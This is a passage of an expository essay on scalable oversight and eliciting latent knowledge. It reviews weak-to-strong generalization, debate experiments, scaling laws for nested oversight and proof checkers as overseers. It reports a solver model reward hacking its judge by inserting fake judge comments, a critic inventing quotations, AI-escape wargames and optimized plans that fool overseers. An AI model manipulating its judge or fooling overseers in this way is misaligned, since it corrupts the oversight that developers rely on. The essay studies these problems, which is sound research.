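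The calculation assumes that the plans arrive at random. The SmartVault's AI instead searches for the plan whose predicted footage looks best. If it considers a million plans and 0.1% of them would fool the aided person, 1,000 are dangerous. The search will choose one of these if it looks even slightly better than every honest plan. A moderate gap is therefore more reassuring for a model that answers questions than for a system that optimizes hard against its overseer's judgement.

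Despite its pessimism about the worst case, ARC did not advise against stronger overseers. If they had to handle a powerful AI at short notice, Christiano and colleagues would push debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as far as possible, and use deliberately tricky inputs to catch bad reporters. They would also train many reporters with different data and regularizers, and treat a plan as dangerous if even one of them reported tampering. A human simulator should report tampering only when a person would, so if just one reporter does so, it is probably the honest one. They thought this approach might plausibly work in practice for a predictor that merely uses unfamiliar concepts, but expected it to almost certainly fail for large models that do their own learning or planning internally.

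## Which concept models pick up in experiments

Researchers who would rely on a model's own concept of truth and researchers who want stronger overseers disagree first about salience, that is, whether a model in training picks up truth more readily than the overseer's belief. If it does, labels from a fallible overseer may be enough. Testing this requires questions that the experimenters can answer and the overseer can't. Many experiments therefore use a small language model as the overseer, because it makes many mistakes and the experimenters can find all of them with an answer key.

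### How far a student gets past its supervisor

Burns and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments at OpenAI in 2023. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for a task. The supervisor then labelled new examples, some of them wrongly, and a much larger model, the strong student, trained on those labels. A second copy of the large model trained on correct labels instead. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of everything the large model knows about the task. The main measure is performance gap recovered (PGR):

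PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is accuracy on test questions, scored against the true answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0%. A student that learned the intended task and none of the mistakes would have a PGR of 100%.

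The PGR doesn't show how many of its supervisor's mistakes a student copied, though. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. One student might give the same answer on all 60 and correct 15 of the other 40, which leaves 25 copied mistakes. Another might get 10 of the 60 wrong and correct 25 of the 40, which leaves 15. Both students score 75%, but the first agrees with its supervisor on 85 questions and the second on 65. Burns's team therefore measured agreement as well as accuracy.

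### What large students learned from small supervisors

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, which covered tasks such as judging sentiment and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which ChatGPT reply people would prefer, which is the task closest to how developers train assistants.

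Longer training could make the results worse. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then began to fall well before the end of one epoch, a single pass through the training data. The student was learning the pattern of the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorizing individual labels, since it had not seen any example twice. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but finding that peak required the true answers.

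EleutherAI's Bayesian explanation is that the student starts with a higher prior on the truth, but the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb. The rise and fall in accuracy fits the earlier calculation, in which predictable errors gradually erase the translator's initial advantage. Burns and colleagues expect that a student given unlimited weak labels would eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly.

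The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. But larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The team's explanation is that a pretrained model has trouble fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data. In further tests, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate.

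An added term in the training objective, called a confidence loss, reduced the copying. In its simplest form, it replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

Target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, the student gives it 20%, and α is 0.5. The student's answer rounds to 0, so the target is 0.45, and the student trains toward "probably false" even though the supervisor rated the claim probably true. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In some cases the student agreed with the supervisor less often than it was right, like the second student in the example above. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and EleutherAI found only weak evidence that it helped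 an 8-billion-parameter student.

The confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already tends to give, whether or not that answer is true, so it helps only if that answer is better than the supervisor's label. If the student initially tended to say what a person would say, the loss would strengthen that tendency.

Burns's team also tested whether they could make a task more salient without labels. They fine-tuned models to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations, leaving out which replies people had preferred. This raised the PGR on the preference task by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

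The researchers also tested how well the true answers could be read from the student's activations. A linear probe trained with true labels on the base model's final activations was 72% accurate on average, whereas a model fine-tuned on true labels was 82% accurate. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on weak labels and then trained a probe on its activations with true labels, the probe was 78% accurate. So training on faulty labels closed 60% of the gap, because it made the true answers easier to read from the activations. This probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of students trained on weak labels in the ordinary way. The student's activations therefore contained more information about the truth than its answers showed, but finding the right direction in those activations required true labels.

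### Recovering nearly the whole gap

In 2026, Anthropic set AI agents to work on improving weak-to-strong training, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to judge which chat replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine parallel agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five days.

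Several of the agents' methods compare the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction and give less weight to examples where the two conflict. One method searches the student's activations for a consistent direction without using labels, then relies on the weak labels that agree with it. This is close to what optimists about salience recommend, and it reached a PGR of 93% on this task.

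However, this depends on the student making good judgements unaided. The researchers tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on code, where the student's own judgements were much weaker. They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise, and they traced this to the base model's preferences being too weak to correct the labels. They suspect a better way of asking the model would have helped.

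The agents also had help that no developer would have on questions beyond human ability. They could not see the test answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get the PGR back each time. This let them search through many training methods and keep the ones that scored well against the true answers. The 97% is good evidence that some method can get true answers from this student, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have identified that method with only the weak labels.

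Other papers report less hopeful results. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that training on weak labels can fail to produce the function the developers wanted. In its experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a filter on internal activations to select reliable weak labels. It also cites theoretical work in which students inherit a supervisor's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes.

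### When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

Cows usually appear in photographs of pastures and camels in photographs of deserts, so a supervisor that has rarely seen a cow in a desert may mislabel it. The background is a spurious feature, one that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (accepted at ICLR 2026), Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) worked out when a student copies such mistakes.

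The answer depends on how common the unusual pictures are. Let s be their share of the supervisor's training data, u their share of the pictures it labels for the student, and t their share of the test. The result is simplest if the student has plenty of data and represents backgrounds in a completely different way from the supervisor. The error due to the spurious feature is then proportional to

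Supervisor: (t − s)²

Student: (u − s)²

with the same constant in both. Suppose unusual pictures make up 5% of the supervisor's training data and 50% of the test, so the supervisor's figure is 0.45², or about 0.20. If the student's pictures also include 5% unusual ones, its figure is zero. If they include 50%, its figure is about 0.20 as well, and the student has inherited this whole part of the error.

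A balanced set of pictures can make the student worse. In a picture of a cow in a desert, the animal and the background suggest different labels, and a biased supervisor is more likely to choose the wrong one. A balanced set contains more such pictures, which give the student more chances to learn the supervisor's bias. Liu and colleagues found the same tendency on four image datasets, including one of land birds and water birds in front of the wrong scenery. When the supervisor's data were biased, the student's advantage over the supervisor shrank as the student's data became more balanced.

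This fits the strategy of training only on questions that the overseer answers reliably. Liu's team tested a related remedy, which retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with wrong labels less. The remedy did better than ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The experiments trained only a final classification layer on fixed image models, so fine-tuning a whole language model might give different results.

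The student's advantage also shrinks when the student and its supervisor represent the spurious feature similarly. This is a concern for human overseers because language models learn many of their associations from human writing.

### Why a small model may be a poor stand-in for a person

Burns and colleagues warned that success in their experiment may overstate how salient truth will be in practice. Their student models had pretrained on text by people, not on the outputs of small models, so they had little reason to represent what a GPT-2-level model would get wrong. Real overseers are people, and a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. Imitating the overseer may therefore be much easier for that model than it was for these students.

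Larger students copied fewer errors, but this trend is hard to extrapolate. If they copied fewer because a small model's errors were hard for them to predict, the trend could reverse with human errors, which larger models should be better at predicting.

The team's second concern was what they called pretraining leakage. The pretraining text already contained people's answers to many of the test questions, or to similar ones. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to elicit. As a first check, the team used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained without labels. These models did much better than AlexNet, so generalization past a weak supervisor doesn't require examples of the skill in pretraining. The check doesn't address the problem of imitation.

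*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK, who gave their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments. The models received each person's demographic details and personality traits, but failed to reproduce either the initial opinions or realistic changes to them. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that models' agreement with human answers to moral scenarios did not reliably hold when the wording changed.

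These results suggest that the human simulator is harder to learn than ARC supposed, at least for now. But guessing one stranger's opinion from their age and personality is harder than the simulator's task. Reviewers who overlook a bug tend to overlook it for the same reason, and a model only has to learn what most of them would miss. Fine-tuning on thousands of their labels would also teach it far more about them than a short description.

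### Reward models that preferred internet text

Models can learn salient concepts from human text instead of the intended ones, even when the training labels are correct. In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which here pick the better of two replies to an instruction. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on one type of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 pairs of instruction types.

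At first the models seemed to have learned what it means to follow an instruction. A 30-billion-parameter model trained only on Python programming was 84% accurate on questions about US history. After training on easy visual-pattern puzzles, it was 75% accurate on much harder ones.

Other tests separated following an instruction from features that usually accompany it. In one simplified example, the prompt asks for the name of an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. The money is irrelevant to a classifier, but a character in a story might well take it. The reward models often failed when the prompt offered money or a free personal trainer for a wrong answer. In other tests, they gave higher scores to replies that imitated human cognitive biases.

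Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour a persona that resembles internet text. The models tended to prefer whichever reply would be more probable as ordinary text. This partly explains the good results too, since a correct answer about history is also the more probable one. To check whether a model just lacked the knowledge, the team compared its score with its score after training on examples of the test task.

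They then gathered the 15 hardest tests into a benchmark. Some techniques that work with a model's internal representations did better than ordinary fine-tuning but still performed near chance or worse on six of the 15.

The training examples had clear right answers, so weak labels can't explain this failure. That makes it one of the closer parallels to ARC's argument. But the models learned to predict what someone on the internet would plausibly write, which is different from what the person checking the answers would believe. The models were also small by present standards.

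### A professor's opinion

In 2026 Canavan and colleagues tested truth directly against someone's stated opinion. They gave Llama 3.1 8B school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked which solution was better. Then they added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution, so that the feature carried no information about which was right.

| Added feature | How it appeared | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
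|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt expresses uncertainty, then mentions that a professor gave the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The researchers tested easy-to-hard and unsupervised methods, including the consistency-based probes described earlier. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the mathematics problems.

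A method that always followed the professor would score 50%, because the professor is right half the time. Suppose another method scores 80% without the professor's opinion and 70% with it. If, on each question, it either follows the opinion or ignores it completely, it must follow it on a third of the questions, since 80 − 30 × ⅓ = 70. The method would then still be answering most questions based on truth, despite the ten-point drop.

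Of the three features, only the professor's answer represents what someone believes, and it caused the largest drop. Canavan's team suggest that it is the most salient of the three to the model. The drop may also partly reflect sensible deference by an unsure model. Professors are usually right about school mathematics, so a model that can't solve the problem has good reason to accept the professor's answer. The model had to judge each pair immediately, without writing out any reasoning, which made its own view of the mathematics less reliable. An overseer's mistakes could still spread in the same way, because people are usually right about the questions they label.

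A second test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement is labeled for factual correctness and for political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt was about leaning, and most methods' answers still did when the prompt was about correctness. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes, each based on one of the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

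With online comments, too, the methods picked up a concept the developers hadn't asked for. Most tracked whether a comment was toxic at least about as well as whether it was sexually explicit, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness. With LIAR, missing knowledge may have contributed. The political leaning of a statement is often obvious from its wording, but an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether a claim about a state budget is correct. If so, the result shows that these methods pick up another concept when the model doesn't know the truth, which is a different failure from picking up that concept when the model does know it.

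To tell the model's own beliefs from human beliefs, the optimists rely on features that show uncertainty where it is appropriate. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with value judgements about politics, which have no correct answer, and ran the methods on Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and uncertain scores to the politics. The methods gave almost equally spread-out scores to both, so confidence alone did not show which questions had an answer the model knew.

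One of their results favours easy labels and larger models. The task was to spot malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The probe trained only on comparisons of numbers scored 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter one. No other method scored above 0.75 on either model. Truth, or something close to it, may therefore become easier to pick out as models grow. The team ran the tests with the professor, the political statements and the online comments only on the smaller model, so nobody knows whether those distractions would have affected results on the larger one less.

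They also tried combining probes and mixing easy labels with unsupervised training, which helped in some tests but not reliably. They did not test any weak-to-strong method or any method that fine-tunes the model, so their results don't contradict the better ones that Burns's team got from fine-tuning with a confidence loss.

### Models that answer one way and represent another

A model that learns to repeat mistakes can still keep track of the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". In one of their 12 datasets, the models judge sums. With Bob in the prompt, they accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. The team fine-tuned eight pretrained models on each dataset, which gave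 96 "quirky" models.

The team then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice. A probe could learn to read either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are nearly always the same when Alice is in the prompt. This is a small version of the choice between a direct translator and a human simulator. The team tested the probes on the hardest quarter of the questions with Bob in the prompt, where the model's answer is often wrong.

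Most probes kept tracking the correct answer. On the same kind of scale, the best method averaged 0.79, about 75% of the way from the 0.53 scored by a probe that learned Bob's mistakes to the ceiling of 0.87. Its training data included no hard questions and no prompts with Bob in them.

Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth, whereas those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well as it can on the easy questions, which requires no labels for hard questions. This rule resembles ARC's penalty for relying on results that the predictor computes late, but ARC also found a counterexample to that penalty.

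Unsupervised probes were less useful. They did much worse when trained on all the data, including the untruthful answers, than when trained on Alice's easy questions. For contrast-consistent search, the share of the gap recovered fell from 54% to 15%. So even a method that needs no labels worked better when trained on examples where the model answered truthfully.

The main weakness of these experiments on the salience question is how the models learned to make mistakes. Each model had already learned the facts in pretraining, and light fine-tuning then added a crude rule for Bob. The fine-tuning may have changed only the last steps toward the answer and not how the model represents the facts, in which case a probe on the middle layers would miss the rule. By contrast, a language model learns about people's beliefs throughout pretraining, so it may represent them in layers just as early as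 the truth.

### What a decisive experiment would need

None of these experiments fairly tests whether a model learns what is true or what its own labellers believe. Small supervisor models make errors that a student model is unlikely to have learned to predict. The professor is a character in the prompt, and the researchers made up the rules behind Bob's mistakes. Evidence from real human errors is thinner. Canavan and colleagues cite 2025 work in which fine-tuning on faulty human supervision made models worse. In the unsupervised elicitation experiments described earlier, training on individual annotators' labels produced a slightly less accurate judge of chatbot replies than training on the model's own labels. These results suggest that human errors do harm, but the loss of accuracy could come from random slips as well as from a model learning what people believe.

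A better test would use questions to which most people confidently give the same wrong answer, but for which the experimenters know the right answer from another source. These could include medical scans that specialists misread before a biopsy settled the diagnosis, or code that passed review and later failed. Each question should have several possible answers, because with only two, a model that copies a human mistake gives the same answer as one that makes its own.

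The model must also be able both to answer truthfully and to simulate the people's answers. To check this, the experimenters could train one copy on the true answers and another on the people's answers, and keep only the test questions on which both copies succeed. The first copy may fail because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, which was the difficulty with the political statements. If the second copy fails, the model can't simulate these people, which was the difficulty with small supervisors.

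A third copy would then train only on other questions that people had answered correctly. On the kept questions, a direct translator would give the true answer and a human simulator would give the popular wrong one. The proportion of each answer would show which concept the model had learned from the labels. If it mostly gave other wrong answers, it would have learned neither.

The experimenters could then add wrong labels a few at a time until the model switched from the truth to the popular mistake. This would replace Christiano's made-up 9,000 bits with a measured number. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, if the model switched after about 50 predictable errors, the truth had a head start of roughly 330 bits. If the model gave the popular answers before seeing any errors, the simulator had the head start.

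The choice of overseer and questions also matters. Burns and colleagues proposed having third graders supervise the strongest models, which would replace a small model's errors with human ones. But adults have written down the right answers to almost everything third graders get wrong, so pretraining leakage would remain. Common misconceptions have the same problem because many web pages correct them. The experiment needs mistakes whose corrections are missing from the pretraining text, for example because they were published later.

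The test should include fine-tuning as well as probes, and the researchers should choose the training method before they see any scores on the disagreement cases. Otherwise they would be using true answers to choose the method, as the Claude agents did. They should also repeat the test on models of several sizes. Larger student models copied fewer of a small model's errors, but if they turned out to copy more of people's errors, the human simulator would become a greater danger as models improved.

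## What stronger overseers achieve, and how many of their labels are needed

When the human simulator and the direct translator disagree, a correct label counts against the human simulator, but only an overseer who can judge such cases can provide that label. Debates and critics help little if the judge still makes the same mistakes as an unaided judge. The value of a stronger overseer therefore depends on how many of those mistakes the overseer avoids and how many corrected labels training needs.

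### Weak models judging strong ones

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues ran an early large test of debate at Google DeepMind, published as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine tasks, from reading comprehension to mathematics, with 128 two-answer questions each. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and models of equal or lower ability judged. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They also recorded how well each judge did with no help.

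Debate beat consultancy on every task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. The comparison with an unaided judge is more important, and its results were mixed. When only the debaters could read the article a question was about, debate helped the judge, though no more than giving the judge the article did. When everyone had the same information, debate helped weaker judges a little or not at all.

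Debate looked better when the models could choose which answer to defend. Judges believed a consultant equally often whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer, so training on their verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes. In debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones only slightly less often.

A later experiment suggests why debate helps some judges and not others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing, and the weaker model judged. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions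 from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking after hearing the critic. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

The successful pairs included judges far weaker than the models they judged. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%, yet debate improved the judge's score by 14 points. Most of the improvement across the three pairs came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and labels that mark wrong solutions as correct do the most damage in training. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

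Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this format than with debate, while two stronger tiers of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people across five experiments. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a mistaken view of the general topic.

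Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighted voting among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These are real improvements, but a coin flip would be right 50% of the time, and an overseer who is right 57.6% of the time supplies poor labels. Under the earlier threshold, aid must correct more than half of an unaided person's mistakes before the labels favour the translator over a simulator of that person. If we treat each participant's first answer as the unaided belief and assume that nobody switched from right to wrong, the debates corrected 16.3 out of every 58.7 mistakes, or 28%, well short of half. They could have corrected half and still ended at 57.6% accuracy only if they also misled about a third of the people who started out right.

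Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges deliberate. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Adding more overseers of the same kind may therefore spread a mistake instead of catching it.

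### Training against a judge

A judge that looks reliable in a single test may fail once a model has had thousands of chances to learn what persuades it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied this on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions, and a smaller model, Flash Lite, judged whether the final answer was right. Flash Lite could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, and it stayed the same while the other model improved during training.

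In the baseline, the solver's reward was the judge's verdict. The solver learned to manipulate the judge, for example by inserting comments written as if the judge had made them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while accuracy fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when correct answers determined the reward, so debate recovered 45% of the gap. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. This stability would be valuable in a field without an answer key, where developers can't tell when to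 stop training.

The researchers got this result only after limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Kenton and colleagues think models will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in a similar way. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made up for most of the judge's weakness.

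The researchers could see all this and adjust the game because they had an answer key. Developers training a model on alignment research or business strategy would have to set the word limit without being able to measure whether the judge was still right. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether debate's benefits carry over to such fields.

### Wider gaps in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight holds up as the gap between overseer and model grows. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess. An overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability

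P = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They measured models of different general ability in four games: debate; Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden killer; Backdoor Code, in which the overseer looks for deliberate flaws in a program; and a wargame in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company. In debate, better models made better judges but not more successful debaters, as supporters of debate would want. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer.

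The researchers then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Each step is more likely to succeed if it is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the rules of the game give the overseer a 400-point advantage, and the model is 400 points more able than the overseer. In a single step, these differences cancel and oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three steps, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%.

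Engels and colleagues estimated success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for the wargame at a gap of 400 points in general ability. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The debates followed the 2024 Google DeepMind set-up, which used two-answer questions, so a judge might have done about as well by guessing. These games are crude stand-ins for real oversight, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. Still, nothing in the results suggests that adding intermediate models is enough to keep an overseer reliable across a wide gap.

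### Proof checkers as overseers

Persuasion has no effect on the proof checker for Lean, the language used for the Riemann hypothesis proof, so the checker can oversee a model far more able than any mathematician when the task is to judge whether a formal proof is valid.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the day after the release, that hardly any of the new proofs seemed to have been understood by a human. A month later, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. It rules out a class of large quantum speedups on random data.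 Aaronson considers the proof correct but does not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

Checkers can also label arguments that might fool people. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an earlier attempt to prove the conjecture was promising enough for a blog post in 2019 but turned out to be fallacious. Nobody could have turned that argument into a proof that Lean accepts. Thousands of plausible but faulty proofs would provide as many disagreement cases with reliable labels, and no person or debate would have to judge them.

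People still have to judge whether the theorem in Lean is the one they wanted. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean checked the final theorems in the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, but that the project's documentation leaves it to a human reader to confirm that the formal statement matches the published conjecture. A model rewarded for accepted proofs could exploit this by proving an easier statement that looks like the intended one. But reading a theorem's statement and definitions is usually much less work than reading its proof, so the checker greatly reduces what people have to get right.

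### Does truth learned in mathematics carry over?

A model that learned only to predict Lean's verdicts would be harmless within mathematics, because the verdicts are right. But Lean can't check whether the diamond is in the SmartVault. A model trained on proofs might answer that question using its general concept of truth, or it might answer with what people would believe.

The earlier calculation shows how the ambiguity could remain. Christiano's illustrative figures were 1,000 bits for the human simulator and 10,000 for the direct translator. Suppose that predicting Lean takes 500 more bits, and a rule for switching between Lean's verdicts and human beliefs takes another 50. A reporter that gives Lean's verdict on proofs and the human answer on everything else would take 1,550 bits. It fits every label from Lean as well as the translator does, so it stays 8,450 bits shorter than the translator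 however many proofs Lean checks.

If truth is instead the more salient concept, the checker is very useful because its verdicts contain none of the predictable human errors that reduce the translator's advantage. Developers could therefore train on very hard problems for as long as they liked.

Radhakrishnan and co-authors proposed relying on this kind of transfer in their 2023 post. Radhakrishnan doubted that the fields people can evaluate are systematically easier than those they can't, although researchers often rank tasks people can do as easiest, tasks they can only evaluate as harder, and tasks they can't even evaluate as hardest. Designing secure cryptographic protocols, for instance, may be as hard as alignment research, and people may have got further with it only because they have put more work into it. Developers could therefore train a model on difficult work in fields where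 people can supply strong labels, then rely on it in a similar field where they can't.

This replaces generalization from easy problems to hard ones with generalization across domains. Radhakrishnan expected generalization across domains to be easier and probably enough for most of the work of making transformative AI safe, with generalization to harder problems needed only later. Whether it is easier depends on the domains. Going from cryptography to another part of computer science seems manageable, but Radhakrishnan conceded that going from cryptography to population ethics might be harder than going from easy problems to hard ones.

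Developers could also use fields with reliable answers to test the model they plan to use. They could hide the correct answers, train the model with the oversight they would use elsewhere, and then see how often the model was right. But a model could probably recognize which fields people can check, and a deceptive one could behave well only in those fields.

The experiments described earlier give mixed evidence on transfer. Reward models trained on Python did well on American history, but detectors trained on some kinds of lies were of little use on others. The proposal needs training on problems that most experts would get wrong to transfer to disagreement cases in a field without a checker, and neither experiment tested that.

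### The number of strong labels

How many strong labels would it take to overcome a preference for the human simulator? Let c be the share of disagreement cases that the aided overseer labels correctly, and suppose that on the rest it repeats the unaided person's mistake. Each correct label moves the odds about 6.6 bits toward the translator, and each mistake moves them back by the same amount. To cancel a head start of B bits, developers need

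Labels on disagreement cases = B / [6.6 × (2c − 1)]

With Christiano's made-up head start of 9,000 bits, this gives:

| Disagreement cases labelled correctly | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 1,360 |
| 90% | about 1,700 |
| 75% | about 2,700 |
| 60% | about 6,800 |
| 50% or less | no number is enough |

An overseer that corrects 90% of the mistakes is therefore almost as good as a perfect one for this purpose, but one that corrects 60% needs five times as many labels as a perfect one. A debate format that raised the share of mistakes corrected from 60% to 75% would save more labels than one that raised it from 90% to 100%. None of these labels count against a simulator of the aided overseer.

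Finding the cases may take more work than labelling them. If one plan in 1,000 would fool an unaided person, a random sample would need about 1.36 million plans to include 1,360 such cases. Developers who can stage attacks on the camera can create these cases instead of searching for them.

Adding labels from unaided people can increase the number of strong labels needed. If developers add a million of these weak labels and 1% are predictable errors, those 10,000 errors move the odds about 66,000 bits toward the simulator. Canceling them takes another 10,000 strong labels on disagreement cases. The correct weak labels may still teach the model the task, which this calculation leaves out.

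### Choosing among weak overseers

Developers may have several weak overseers to choose from, such as models of different sizes or experts in different fields. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate overseer may not be the best teacher, because a student filters out errors that depend on something it can't represent. An overseer with large errors of this kind may be a better teacher than one with small errors that the student copies in full.

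Li and Cai prove that developers can't work out which supervisor is the better teacher from unlabelled data alone. In their example, each question consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can use only u and z. Two supervisors give these answers:

Supervisor 1: 2u + z + v

Supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The right answer is ½u + v in world A and −(½u + v) in world B.

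A student trained on supervisor 1 learns 2u + z, because it can't use v. In world A its average squared error is (2 − ½)² + 1² + 1² = 4.25. In world B the first term becomes (2 + ½)², and the error is 8.25. For a student of supervisor 2, it is the other way round:

| | Error in world A | Error in world B |
|---|---|---|
| Student of supervisor 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student of supervisor 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
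| Student of the best blend | 2 | 2 |

The best blend gives supervisor 1 a weight of 5/8 in world A and 3/8 in world B. But the questions and both supervisors' answers are the same in the two worlds, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which weights to use. One correct label is enough to tell the worlds apart. For example, when u and v are both +1, the right answer is 1.5 in world A and −1.5 in world B.

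Real problems have more than two possible worlds, but the number of labels can still be modest. With m supervisors, the best weights depend on at most m − 1 unknown quantities. Given n correct labels, which may contain random noise, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

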